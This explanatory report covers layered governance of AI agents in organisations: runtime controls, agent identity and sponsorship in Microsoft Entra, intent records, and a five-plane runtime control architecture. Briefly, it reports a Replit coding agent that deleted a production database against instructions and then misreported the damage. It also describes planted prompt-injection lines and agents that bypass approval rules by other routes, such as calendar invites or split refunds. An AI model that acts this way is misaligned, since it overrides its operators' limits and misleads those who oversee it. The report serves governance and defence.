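# Layered governance of AI agents in organisations and the record of what the organisation wants

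## AI agents in organisations and the three layers of governing them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and acts through software tools, with limited human involvement in each step. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers, screen job applicants and prepare compliance memos, and some let them change records or move money. Governing these agents means deciding what they may do, checking that they stay within those limits, and being able to explain afterwards who was responsible and why the limits were chosen.

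Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Software that follows fixed rules is sometimes called an agent too. Agents built on language models are harder to govern because no engineer has specified their steps in advance.

Dayos, an automation firm featured in IMDA's guide, uses an agent to process its internal IT tickets. The agent judges how urgent and complex each ticket is, then either resolves it or passes it to a person. It resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it writes a diagnosis and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it runs. People handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

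### How instructions, tools and credentials fit together

Suppose an online shop runs a refund agent, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The software around the model sends it the agent's standing instructions (the "system prompt", plain text describing its role and limits), the customer's message and the order history. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as "refund order 4417, $64". The software sends that request to the shop's payment system, using an account and a secret key that the shop created for the agent. It then returns the result to the model, which picks the next step, perhaps an email to the customer. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

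The instructions influence what the model attempts. The tools determine which attempts can become actions. Without a refund tool, for example, the agent can promise a refund but cannot pay one. The credentials determine whether the payment system accepts the request. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, its freedom to choose its own steps. An agent can have little autonomy but a large action-space if it follows a very tight script and has credentials for the entire payment system.

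Instructions alone are an unreliable way to limit an agent. The consultancy Bain recounts a widely reported case from 2025 in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database during a code freeze, against repeated instructions, and then wrongly told the developer that the deletion was irreversible. Other text the model reads can also interfere with its instructions. An agent can be redirected if it treats a paragraph planted in a supplier's email as a command, so Bain wants the platform to keep rules strictly separate from content. IMDA advises removing or restricting a tool instead of asking the agent not to use it.

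### Three questions about the same action

The controls that organisations put around agents can be sorted by purpose into three layers. One determines whether an action may proceed, another establishes who is acting and on whose authority, and the third establishes what the organisation wants and why.

Runtime controls deal with whether the action may proceed. A runtime control is a check that operates while an agent is working and can allow, change, delay or stop an action. Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software vendor meshIQ, describes a simple one in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*. Refunds below $100 go through automatically and anything above $100 waits for a person to confirm. Basu's point is that the same rule, if it exists only in the prompt, remains an instruction. A check in the execution path can read the proposed tool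 call, including the amount, while there is still time to stop the payment. (His wording leaves a refund of exactly $100 undecided, which is the kind of gap that a policy document can live with and a programmer has to close.)

People asked to approve an agent's actions may do so without thinking about them. IMDA suggests measuring how often approvers reject or modify actions and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate or very fast responses may mean that they aren't reviewing the actions properly.

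Knowing who is acting depends on agent identity, which means giving an agent its own account and credentials so that the organisation can limit the agent's access and attribute actions to it. The US standards agency NIST explains the problem with sharing credentials in terms that predate agents: identity management creates accountability by verifying who is attempting a transaction and what permissions they have. If the refund agent uses a clerk's login, its transactions will be logged under the clerk's name.

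IMDA wants organisations to go beyond giving each agent a separate account by linking its identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and recording whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent permissions they do not have themselves. This becomes difficult when agents start other agents. An agent's delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which it received its authority. Current authentication systems mostly assume a single individual and handle long chains poorly.

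That leaves organisational intent, which is what the organisation wants an agent to achieve, the limits it sets, how it ranks competing goals, and its reasons. An intent record is any written form of this that people or machines can consult. It does not need a review date or an owner (the named person who answers for the agent). A paragraph in a system prompt counts, and so does an old policy PDF if someone can find it.

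Microsoft security researchers Copty, Haiby and Hen (2026) have come closest to treating the record of what the organisation wants as a layer of its own. In *Governing AI Agent Behavior*, they advise organisations to map every agent identity to all of its intent documents and to update those documents as systems and contexts change. They use "organisational intent" more narrowly than this report does, mainly for policies, standards and operational constraints. Bain asks for a job description for each agent, with explicit goals and limits, plus a central registry that lists its permissions, degree of autonomy, ownership, life-cycle stage and permitted models. The list does not include reasons. One consultancy's list proves little, but the omission is easy to understand because an unrecorded reason, unlike a missing permission, does not immediately stop software from working.

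### The refund limit a year later

In the same invented shop, the manager of customer service discovers in March that fraudsters have been claiming refunds for goods that arrived intact. Most of the false claims fall between $120 and $200. She sets a limit of $100 for the agent. It pays refunds up to that amount without approval, and a clerk reviews larger ones. Over the next year she leaves for another job, prices rise by 12%, and the shop replaces its refund system.

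The runtime control still works after all this. Engineers copied the rule into the new system, and anyone can test it by requesting a refund of $101 and checking that it is held. But a coffee machine that cost $95 now costs $106.40, so a claim that would have gone straight through last spring now goes to the clerk, although nobody has changed the rule. The old system also counted delivery charges towards the $100, while the new one counts only the goods. Which version is correct depends on what the limit was for, and the engineers couldn't tell that from the number they copied.

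The identity layer also works fairly well. Staff can establish that the agent, not a clerk, paid the refund on order 4417, and which permissions it used. The owner field in the registry names either someone who has left or her successor. If it names the successor, he has the authority to change the limit, but he still has to decide what it should be. Adjusting it for inflation would make it $112. If the new system itself screens for fraud, perhaps the limit could be removed. If fraudsters have learned to claim $90 at a time, it should be lowered.

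He can start to answer only if his predecessor left something like this:

> Refunds up to $100, including delivery, need no approval. We set this limit because of false claims in March, mostly between $120 and $200. We would rather make some honest customers wait a day than pay false claims. We should review the limit if prices or fraud checks change. The head of customer service owns this rule.

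That is a complete intent record, and it took a few minutes to write. It ranks two conflicting goals, settles how to treat delivery charges, and assigns the decision to a post instead of a person. It also shows the successor that the limit is due for review, because prices have changed and the fraud checks may have too. To choose a new limit, he still needs to find out what the fraud looks like now. Without the record, he would have only the $100 figure and a guess at the reason for it, and he would probably leave the limit alone because he would be held responsible if a change went wrong.

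### Departing from the record, and a record that is out of date

Suppose the agent pays a refund of $140 without approval. This is intent drift: the agent's behaviour departs from the recorded intent. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, define it formally. Let $P$ be a structured profile of the agent's purpose and limits, $a_t$ the agent's behaviour at step $t$, and $h_t$ the context at that step. A function $C$ equals 1 if the behaviour is consistent with the profile and 0 if it is not. For a whole run of the agent, $\tau$,

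$$\text{Drift}(\tau, P) \iff \exists t : C(a_t, h_t, P) = 0.$$

A single inconsistent step is enough to count as drift. When a customer demands $140 at once or hides an instruction in an email, drift occurs only if the agent acts on it.

Suppose the agent holds the $106.40 refund for the coffee machine, as the rule requires, but the shop would much rather it had paid. The agent has done nothing wrong, but the record is outdated, meaning that it no longer matches what the organisation wants. In the notation above, $C = 1$ at every step, so even a perfect drift detector would raise no alarm, because it compares behaviour with $P$, which is itself outdated.

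Copty and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They assume that the policies behind a profile are authentic, but not that the policies are complete or that the profile represents them correctly. They expect an organisation to rebuild the profile only when the agent's configuration or its governing policies change. In the shop, the new refund system might prompt a rebuild because it changes the agent's tools. A rise in prices would not prompt one, and a rebuild from the old policy text would produce $100 again.

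People confuse these failures partly because both look like the agent doing something the organisation didn't want. Their remedies can conflict. Stricter enforcement reduces drift, but it makes an outdated record more harmful because it also removes the clerk who would have made an informal exception for the coffee machine.

Cyber Sierra, another company in IMDA's guide, had a problem similar to the outdated record. It built an agent that fills in security questionnaires from a client's policy documents. During early development, the agent gave inaccurate answers when the files contained several versions of the same document, some of them expired. The team fixed this by attaching version and expiry data so that the agent used only current documents, but limits like the shop's $100 rarely have an expiry date.

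At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy firm that IMDA also describes, the human resources director issues a new credential to the payroll agent before each monthly run. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the thresholds for expense claims, and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Because somebody has to restate the limits every month, it is hard for them to stay in force unnoticed after the person who set them has left. The director could still sign the same figures out of habit when the reasons for them no longer apply.

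"Intent drift" has other meanings in the research literature. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) uses it for agents that lose track when a user revises or withdraws part of a request. *AgenticOS* (2026) uses it for a mismatch between the purpose an agent declares on admission to a system and the actual purpose of its code.

### What other authors mean by "layer"

Most published stacks sort controls by something other than the question each control answers. Aryaka's *Enterprise AI Agent Governance*, from a network and security vendor, divides them by lifecycle stage: building the agent, configuring it for deployment, and running it. Ownership and purpose fall under deployment, alongside tool permissions and cost limits. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) uses "layer" for software components, with reusable designs in one layer, production execution in another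 and user interfaces in a third. In their Microsoft post, Copty and colleagues treat layers as sources of authority and rank the organisation above the agent's role, its developer and its user. Others use the word "plane", as in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026).

The shop's $100 limit has a place in each scheme because it is at once a deployment setting, a rule that the execution software enforces, and an expression of what the organisation wants. Two companies can therefore both report "three layers of governance" when their layers have almost nothing in common.

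Several publications also identify a missing layer, and each names a different one. Centric Consulting's *Enterprise AI Governance Is Missing Its Third Layer* identifies the gap as permission from the outside platforms on which an agent operates. *The AI Intervention Layer*, published by ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, says that most enterprise deployments can log what happened but cannot interrupt what is about to happen. Cognizant (2026) proposes a "system of trust" as the fourth layer of enterprise software. All three publishers may be right about the organisations they have seen. But the claim that most organisations lack an intent record also asserts a missing layer, and it needs better support than a diagram showing a gap.

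### Four questions for any arrangement

Since the labels are unreliable, it helps to ask the same things of every design, professional practice or law:

- Where does the organisation write down the purpose?
- Who may change it?
- What triggers a review?
- Do the reasons survive when systems and staff change?

Each of these is harder than it looks, even in the shop. The purpose might be written in the prompt or a policy, or known only to the former manager. It can also be unclear who may change it. IMDA suggests that senior leaders set the goals and permitted uses of agents while product teams define their design and requirements, but a refund limit could plausibly be either group's responsibility.

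IMDA's list of review triggers includes modified tools, changes in business context, degraded performance and new compliance requirements, so the replacement of the shop's refund system would count and the rise in prices probably would too. The manager's departure is not on the list. The list is only illustrative, and one could stretch "business context" to include a resignation, but an organisation that copied the list literally would not hold a review when the only person who knew the reason left.

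An organisation can test whether the reasons for the limit survive. After the software has changed, it can give the written material to somebody who was not there when the limit was set and ask them why it is $100.

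## A runtime control design with five planes

In the refund shop, the $100 limit held up best as a runtime control. Krti Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, published in June 2026, extends runtime control well beyond a spending limit. It describes a single decision point for everything an agent tries to do, a way to trace authority through several agents, and a sealed record of each decision. It is a specification, and Tallam has built only its central component.

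Tallam appears to work for Kamiwaza, judging by the email address in the byline. Computer Weekly's *Kamiwaza 1.0* describes the company's product as a secure platform for running AI in heavily regulated industries, so the company would gain if firms in those industries decided they needed controls like these. Tallam also discloses taking part in an industry group on the subject, apparently the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group*. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026) sets out that group's design, which also intercepts, evaluates and records each action before it runs.

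### Why not use an ordinary policy engine?

A policy engine is a program that checks whether an action is permitted. Other software sends it a request, such as "may the refund agent pay $64 on order 4417?", and the engine compares the request with written rules and returns an answer. The rules are policy as code, meaning software evaluates them automatically. Many companies already run such engines, but Tallam gives five reasons they fall short for agents.

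These engines evaluate one request at a time, but an agent plans a series of actions. Reading a confidential report and emailing a customer may each be fine, but a plan to do one and then the other could leak the report's contents. The engines also keep no memory between requests, so they evaluate the email as if the agent had never read the report.

Two of the reasons concern authority. Engines are designed for a single requester, so when a clerk hands a task to a planning agent and that agent hands part of it to another agent, the engine usually identifies only the last caller. Their rules also define permissions in absolute terms, with no built-in way to express "this agent may do whatever the planning agent could, except pay refunds". Finally, engines either allow or refuse a request, when an organisation might prefer to change it or ask a person.

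That last complaint is too strong. Open Policy Agent, a widely used engine, documents its decisions as "not limited to simple yes/no or allow/deny answers". Its rules can return structured data, which could include an instruction to send the refund to a clerk. It lacks the machinery to hold the refund, find the clerk and restart the agent afterwards. An organisation could also put the session's history into every request. Tallam dismisses this as a "pathology" for correctness and performance, but doesn't measure it.

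Tallam's practical advice is milder than the paper's opening argument. An organisation can keep its existing policy language for single requests and build the rest around it. The complete design needs a language that covers whole delegation chains and session history and can return several kinds of answer. Tallam says no current language does all this, and the paper doesn't propose one.

### One decision and four places to enforce it

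A "plane" here is a part of a company's infrastructure with its own controls and often its own team. Most large companies already have four. The network plane controls which systems may connect, how often and with what encryption. The identity plane issues and checks credentials. The endpoint plane checks the machine or software environment where an action will run, and the data plane restricts which records an agent may access.

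Normally each plane decides separately, using only the information available to it. The firewall detects a connection to an approved address, and the identity system receives a valid credential. Neither has information about the agent's plan or who delegated the task, so an action can pass all four checks without anyone having authorised it.

Tallam adds a reasoning plane that decides once how to respond to each proposed action and leaves the other four planes to carry out the decision. It bases this decision on the delegation chain behind the action, the agent's plan, the state of the session and earlier decisions. It returns the chosen response, a separate instruction for each of the other four planes, and an evidence record of the decision. The reasoning plane is an ordinary algorithm with no random step, not a second language model, so the same inputs always produce the same decision.

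If a plane can't carry out its instruction, the default is to stop the action. This is safe but can be disruptive. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), which describes a similar design, lists among its drawbacks that outages cause actions to be denied. Tallam relaxes the rule for low-stakes actions, where the data plane may report afterwards and trigger a reversal if it failed. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in the same part of Tallam's paper that no action may proceed while enforcement is incomplete.

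### Fetching a quarterly report

Tallam deliberately uses a mundane example, in which a user asks an agent to summarise a quarterly finance report and save the summary in a private draft folder. The agent's first action is to fetch the report, and the reasoning plane can intervene at seven points along the way.

1. Plan formation: the agent plans to fetch the report, summarise it and save the draft. The reasoning plane checks the whole plan, including against a rule that a session which reads finance documents must not write to an externally shared folder. The draft folder is private, so the plan may proceed.
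2. Context retrieval: before the search runs, the data plane limits it to finance documents that the user may read. Even a very broad query can't return anything else.
3. Tool selection: the agent picks the document-reading tool. The reasoning plane agrees, but removes the agent's permission to write externally for the rest of the session.
4. Argument generation: the agent specifies the document and the fields it wants. The reasoning plane rewrites the request so that personal details will arrive as stand-in codes.
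5. Action commit: the reasoning plane saves a checkpoint and lets the call go out. Until this moment, stopping the action would have left nothing to undo.
6. Output return: the report comes back, and the reasoning plane checks that it is within scope and that the codes are in place before the agent uses it.
7. Audit emission: the system seals a record of what it decided at each point.

The design handles planted instructions by removing a permission at tool selection. Suppose the report contains a hidden line telling the agent to send a copy to an outside address. The agent can't obey, because it lost the permission it would need before it read the line. The reasoning plane doesn't try to recognise the line as an attack.

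Much of this depends on the software that runs the agent. All such software allows intervention when a tool call goes out, but little of it allows intervention during plan formation, which Tallam considers the most valuable point because it comes earliest and covers the whole plan. Some agents have no separate plan, only the text the model is about to generate next. A company that can intervene only at the tool call has access to only one of the seven points, and Tallam concedes that it gets only a fraction of the protection.

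### The six responses

At each point, the reasoning plane can choose from six responses. The examples below use the refund shop.

| Response | What happens | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent stops until a condition resolves or a time limit passes. | A refund waits while the engine rechecks the agent's permissions. |
| Escalate | A person, a more authorised agent or an outside workflow takes the decision, and the agent waits. | A clerk decides on a $140 refund. |
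| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions. | The agent can open this customer's orders but no others. |
| Modify | The engine rewrites the proposed action before it takes effect. | The engine replaces a card number with a code. |
| Defer | The action waits for a condition, and the engine decides again if a deadline passes first. | A refund waits for the warehouse to scan the returned kettle. |
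| Rollback | The system returns to a checkpoint and runs actions that undo what has happened since. | The shop reverses a credit to the wrong account. |

The definitions of pause and defer differ mainly in what happens when time runs out. A pause that reaches its limit lets the agent resume, while a deferral goes back for a new decision. Anyone implementing the design would want to choose carefully between them for a large payment.

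Tallam does not include plain permission or refusal among the six, treating refusal as a pause that never ends and permission as a special case. Yet permission is the answer at four of the seven points in the finance example.

Rollback requires the most from the surrounding systems, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Tallam wants organisations to classify these actions in advance and require explicit authorisation for them. In the paper's banking case, a person must approve every transfer before the agent commits it.

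An agent may get around an approval rule by finding another route to the same result. If a company requires approval for external emails, an agent can instead send the details to an outsider in a calendar invitation. Tallam attaches the approval to the permission to send information outside the company, which covers both routes.

This works less well for refunds. Tallam describes a support agent that needs approval above a threshold and could avoid that requirement by issuing several small credits. Tallam proposes escalating any action that uses the permission to give away money. Taken literally, this would also send the $64 kettle refund to a clerk, so the threshold would have no effect. To keep the threshold, the engine would have to add up payments, and Tallam doesn't specify over what period or across which sessions.

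### How authority shrinks along a delegation chain

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), an earlier paper by Tallam, argues that authorisation in a multi-agent system has to hold at every point in the network of delegations, so checking it only at the entrance isn't enough. The five-plane design expresses this requirement as a rule about sets.

Each link $i$ in a delegation chain $\Pi$ records who is delegating, a set of capabilities $K_i$, the time, and how long the delegation lasts. A capability is permission to perform one operation on one resource, possibly with conditions. Nobody can delegate a capability they lack, so $K_{i+1} \subseteq K_i$. Let $K'_i$ be the set that remains after the system removes expired capabilities. The agent's effective authority is the intersection of these sets along the chain:

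$$K^*(\Pi) = \bigcap_{i=0}^{n} K'_i.$$

Suppose a clerk in the shop delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a payment agent. At 4:45 pm, nothing has expired and the sets are

$$\begin{aligned}
K'_0 &= \{\text{read orders, pay refunds, email customers}\}\\
K'_1 &= \{\text{read orders, pay refunds}\}\\
K'_2 &= \{\text{read orders, pay refunds}\}.
\end{aligned}$$

The payment agent can read orders and pay refunds. It can't email customers, although the clerk can.

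So far the intersection has done nothing, because each set already lies inside the one before it and the answer is simply the last set. It matters once capabilities expire. Say the clerk received the refund permission at 9:00 am for eight hours, and the payment agent received it at 4:30 pm for one hour. One hour is less than eight, so this satisfies Tallam's condition that a delegated capability may not have a longer lifetime than its parent. But the agent's copy runs until 5:30 and the clerk's ends at 5:00. At 5:10, "pay refunds" has dropped out of $K'_0$, and

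$$K^*(\Pi) = \{\text{read orders}\}.$$

The rule also deals with the confused deputy, an old security problem in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful program to misuse its authority. An agent acting for the clerk can't exceed the clerk's authority, whatever permissions it has for other work. Each delegator signs its link cryptographically, so an attacker can't add a capability undetected without stealing a key.

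Losing authority early is harder to handle. The chain records what each delegator held at the time of delegation, and Tallam explicitly excludes capabilities gained or lost since. If the shop dismisses the clerk at 4:40, the sets above stay the same, and the payment agent can go on paying refunds until 5:00 unless another control stops it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), another architecture for agents, lists missing revocation as a typical failure of delegation. Tallam relies on short lifetimes to limit the damage and forbids delegations without an end date. For longer work, a controller renews the delegation at intervals.

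### The invariants and the tests

Tallam condenses the design into four invariants, properties that should hold whatever the agent does:

- Composed authority: no single plane can authorise an action alone. The record must show that the reasoning plane decided, that each relevant plane carried out its instruction, and that the results agree.
- Mediation coverage: the reasoning plane is present at every observable point in the agent's run and can use any of the six responses there.
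- Bounded composite authority: no action uses a capability outside $K^*(\Pi)$, and nobody can alter the chain without causing a signature check to fail.
- Evidence sufficiency: each record shows who acted, under what authority, on what, under which policy and with what result, and makes later alteration detectable. If some records are missing, the others still put a limit on what could have happened.

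Tallam argues for these from the structure of the design and says the paper doesn't formally prove them. At least one, coverage, needs rewording. Tallam claims that all six responses are available at every point, but the information Tallam says each point must save supports all six at only four of the seven points. For example, context retrieval doesn't support rollback, and argument generation doesn't support defer.

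The measurements come from a program that implements the policy-engine core and simulates the agent and the four enforcing planes. Tallam generated 5,000 random delegation chains, up to six links deep. The effective authority the program computed matched the formal intersection every time, and the program rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate a capability that the parent lacked. These scores show that the code follows the definition, but any correct implementation should get 100%.

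To measure speed, Tallam ran 20,000 decisions against a policy of 32 clauses. Mean times ranged from 4.9 to 15.4 microseconds for chains of one to 16 links, and 99% of decisions took less than 20 microseconds. An agent's action typically takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds, so the decision adds almost no delay. Carrying out the decision could take much longer, particularly if the data plane has to classify individual records, and the program only simulates that part.

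The tests of the evidence records are more informative because one of them exposed a weakness. In 2,000 trials, Tallam deleted one record at random from a log in which each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before. The links alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. They missed the cases where the deleted record was the last one, because no later entry was linked to it. Regularly signing the latest entry raised detection to 100%. In a separate test of 1,000 artificial workflows, the program reconstructed events from incomplete records and never ruled out an action that had occurred.

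Tallam also replayed a few attacks, without using a language model. When the simulated agent read something confidential and then tried to send a message outside, the program narrowed the agent's permissions. It also refused a write by a second agent that lacked the capability, and rejected a forged delegation. Tallam proposes testing the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests, but hasn't done so. Tallam suggests that the design will reduce usefulness only slightly, citing CaMeL, an earlier defence for single agents, which completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% without a defence. That result is encouraging for CaMeL, but it is weak evidence about a design with five planes and seven points of intervention.

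### Whose intent does the design judge?

Tallam describes the reasoning plane as adjudicating "intent", meaning the agent's plan (the steps it is about to take) rather than organisational intent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* uses the word for an objective that someone submits to the system. That is closer to organisational intent, but an objective for one job needn't include the organisation's reasons or how it ranks competing goals.

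In one of Tallam's cases, a user asks an agent to "clean up my calendar for next week", and the agent cancels meetings that the user meant to keep, though it has permission for every cancellation. Tallam suggests a policy that escalates any plan to cancel more than a certain number of meetings. This would probably help, but the engine still couldn't tell a useful meeting from a pointless one. It would be comparing the plan with a number that, like the shop's $100 limit, somebody chose as a substitute for what the user wants.

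The closest thing the design has to a record of the organisation's purpose is the policy store, which holds versioned rules for the reasoning plane to evaluate. A rule can require approval for refunds above $100, but the design doesn't require anyone to record why the shop chose that limit or which of its goals comes first. Tallam considers and rejects further planes for monitoring, compliance and model behaviour, but doesn't consider one for the organisation's purposes.

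The paper only briefly covers who may change the rules. Tallam expects security and platform teams to review and test changes as they would code, and wants a policy language that security teams can write in. The paper doesn't assign anyone to approve changes or name an owner for each rule. The head of customer service, who understands the refund fraud, has no defined role in this process.

The paper also doesn't set a review date for a policy or list events that should prompt a review. A dispute could prompt one. If the clerk complains that the engine held a $106.40 refund for a coffee machine, an operator can trace the decision to the responsible clause and reproduce it exactly. That helps find bugs, but here the clause is working as written. Tallam also proposes measuring how often the system blocks actions that it should have allowed under "correct policy". To count the coffee machine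 as an error, someone must already know that the $100 limit is out of date. Delegations expire and need regular renewal, but a controller can renew the agent's authority without anyone rereading the policy.

Each evidence record holds the full delegation chain, the decision, the policy clauses behind it, reports from the enforcing planes, links to related records and a cryptographic seal. Nobody can edit a sealed record, so corrections have to go into new ones. If the shop keeps the records (Tallam leaves retention to the organisation), the manager's successor can find out years later that the system held that refund because a clause sets the limit at $100. He won't learn from them why the limit is $100 unless somebody wrote the reason in a comment.

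Tallam comes close to this problem when discussing adoption. Before a company can use the design, it has to express its protections as policy, and at many companies these exist only in "process and convention". Tallam says that putting them into words is organisational work that the architecture can't do, and that companies systematically underestimate it. The paper gives no data for this, so it is one practitioner's impression. This work would also produce only rules about approvals, permissions and actions to keep apart, without a record of why the company chose them.

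## Agent identity and what happens when an agent's owner leaves

Tallam's evidence records identify the agent behind each action, but another system has to issue the agent's account and track who is responsible for it. Microsoft Entra Agent ID does this for companies that use Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts and permissions. It requires a responsible person for every agent and has a procedure for replacing that person. It is therefore a good test of the problem in the refund shop, where the reasons for the $100 limit were lost when the manager who set it left.

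### How an agent gets an account

Agents used to reach other systems through tools that had accounts of their own, as Microsoft explains. A log could therefore identify the payment tool without identifying the agent that used it. Agent ID gives the agent itself an account. A company creates a blueprint, which is a kind of template, and then creates one or more agent identities from it. The agent identity is the account that receives permissions. An agent that needs a mailbox or a presence in Teams can also have a user account, paired with its identity. (A fourth type of object lets a blueprint from one organisation create identities in another.)

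An employee's user account belongs to the person who signs in with it. A service account belongs to a piece of software and normally has its own key or certificate. No person signs in with an agent identity in Microsoft Entra. It uses the credentials of the blueprint it was made from instead of its own key, according to the security firm Semperis, and disabling the blueprint disables every identity made from it. Microsoft also blocks agent identities from highly privileged directory roles, according to Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

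The accounts don't always separate one agent from another. In Foundry, one of Microsoft's platforms for building agents, all the unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and each gets its own only when it is published. Some logs also don't show which requests came from agents. The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches Microsoft 365 data, list agent identities as applications and agents' user accounts as users. Microsoft acknowledges that an investigator has to combine these logs with the sign-in logs to identify the agents' requests.

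An agent can also have an identity before anyone has approved the agent. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool that lets staff build agents with little programming, creates the identity when someone creates the agent, before it is published or reviewed. The consultancy Simform says that companies have been unable to opt out of this since July 2026, so abandoned drafts keep their identities until somebody deletes them.

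### Sponsors and technical owners

Microsoft splits responsibility for an agent between two roles. The "sponsor" is the person who answers for the agent. The "owner" is a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials, so "technical owner" is a clearer name. Nobody can create an agent identity without a sponsor, but a technical owner is optional.

Microsoft expects sponsors to understand the agent's business purpose. They decide whether the company still needs the agent, and they request and justify its permissions. During a security incident they may have to judge whether the agent's behaviour was expected. In the shop, the customer service manager would be the sponsor and an engineer the technical owner.

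Sponsors have much less power than this job description suggests. They can disable an agent, delete it in a way that others can reverse, and change who its sponsors are. They can't switch a disabled agent back on. (Microsoft's page used to say they could, and Entradiff records the correction.)

When someone creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, that person becomes the sponsor by default. In Copilot Studio, that person is whoever built the agent, and Simform found no documented setting that would let a company choose a different default. Someone who builds an agent as a small experiment could end up accountable for it after a whole department comes to rely on it.

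A May 2026 post by Microsoft's developers, *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities*, describes sponsors as "a critical attribution mechanism" that lets an administrator look up who is responsible for an agent. A directory can reliably return that person's name, but it can't check whether they understand the agent.

### How permissions expire

The main way to grant an agent temporary permissions is an access package, a bundle of permissions with rules about who may request it, who approves it and when it ends. The agent can request one, its sponsor can request one for it, or an administrator can assign one directly. Entra notifies the sponsor as the end date approaches, and the sponsor can ask for an extension, which may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses access.

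Having access packages expire unless a sponsor extends them is a good default, because a forgotten agent loses its permissions instead of keeping them. However, this only covers permissions granted through a package. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that direct assignments lack expiry, approval and audit controls. Also, if letting a package lapse would, for example, stop all refunds the next morning, most sponsors will extend it before considering whether they should.

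In one Microsoft demonstration, the access package requires a business justification as well as the sponsor's approval. The justification is the closest the product comes to recording a reason. For the refund agent, it might explain why the agent may use the payment system, but probably not the $100 limit, because that limit is a rule in the shop's own software, not a permission in Entra.

Reviews of the whole agent are newer. In May, Microsoft staff told customers that companies could require sponsors to verify their agents periodically, but that this had to be done manually for the time being (Microsoft, 2026). Entradiff has since logged preview versions of two automated policies. One calls for periodic reconfirmation and can set a minimum number of sponsors. The other notifies the agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455.

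The inactivity policy should catch abandoned drafts, but it won't catch an agent that still runs every night for a project that ended last year. An agent can also be only partly switched off. Rencore's *Policies for Microsoft Agent 365*, the documentation for a product that looks for such problems, describes cases where someone has disabled an agent's user account but left its identity enabled. The agent loses its mailbox but can still obtain access tokens and act through its other permissions.

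### The manager's last day

Suppose the shop has prepared for departures with Microsoft's ready-made workflow, which requires a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. By default, Microsoft runs the workflow on the leaving date in the employee's directory entry. It does three things:

1. It emails the customer service manager's own boss, say the operations director, about the change of sponsor.
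2. It emails anyone who sponsors the same agents jointly with her.
3. It finds every agent identity she sponsors, adds the director as a sponsor and removes her.

The agent therefore goes to her boss, the director, rather than to her successor, whom the shop may not have hired yet. The director can pass it on later, but no step in the workflow prompts this.

The sample email in Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* tells the recipient that "you have taken over their agent ID sponsorships". It names the employee but doesn't list the agents or their purposes. The shop can rewrite the message, but the placeholders Microsoft lists for inserting details automatically cover the employee and her manager, not the agents. To include each agent's purpose, the shop would probably have to add its own step to the workflow.

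The new sponsor does not have to accept the handover. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* promises "explicit notification and human acknowledgment" of every change, but the three tasks only send emails and update the directory. The director is the sponsor even if they never open the email, and the agent keeps paying refunds.

Sources disagree about what happens at a company that hasn't set up the workflow. Microsoft's overview of agent governance says that sponsorship passes automatically to the leaver's manager. The configuration guide agrees, but warns that this happens silently and that "no human actively knows" about the new responsibility. Simform argues that the transfer happens only if an administrator has added the task to a workflow, and that otherwise the agent keeps running under a former employee's name.

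Simform sells help with this kind of problem, and its example of a finance manager who resigns is hypothetical. But its concern is reasonable, because the task would hardly be needed if the transfer always happened automatically. The task might exist mainly for sponsors who change jobs within the company, since Microsoft promises automatic transfer only when they leave, but Microsoft also includes it in the template for leavers. A company that needs to know whether the transfer works could make a test account the sponsor of a harmless agent, remove the account, and check whether the agent gets a new sponsor.

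Even with the workflow in place, the transfer to a manager requires the leaver's directory entry to name one. Microsoft lists this as a prerequisite, and Simform found no documented fallback if the field is blank. The field could easily be blank after a reorganisation or when two people in the same reporting line leave a few months apart.

Adding more sponsors helps, because the others remain when one leaves. Microsoft also accepts some kinds of group as sponsors, including dynamic groups, whose membership follows rules about employees' directory entries. The shop could define a group containing whoever has the job title "head of customer service". This would tie responsibility to the post, as the shop's intent record did, and a successor would become a sponsor as soon as HR entered the title. If the post were vacant for two months, the group would still be listed as the agent's sponsor but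 would have no members.

### What the new sponsor inherits

The operations director can now disable the refund agent and must decide whether it should continue. The agent has the same permissions as the day before. The director can look up its status, its permissions, who else is responsible for it and when it has signed in. Its entry also has a description, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*.

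If the manager used the description to explain what the agent is for, that explanation stays with the agent. The transfer doesn't check whether she filled in the description or whether it is still true. Any justification she gave for a permission might also help, if the director knows to look for it. The director can learn why she chose $100 only if she wrote her reasons down somewhere the director can find them. The handover therefore reliably passes on a name and some powers, but not necessarily the agent's purpose.

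Microsoft's list of what sponsors may do doesn't include editing an agent's properties, so a sponsor, who is supposed to understand the agent's purpose, may have to ask a technical owner to record it.

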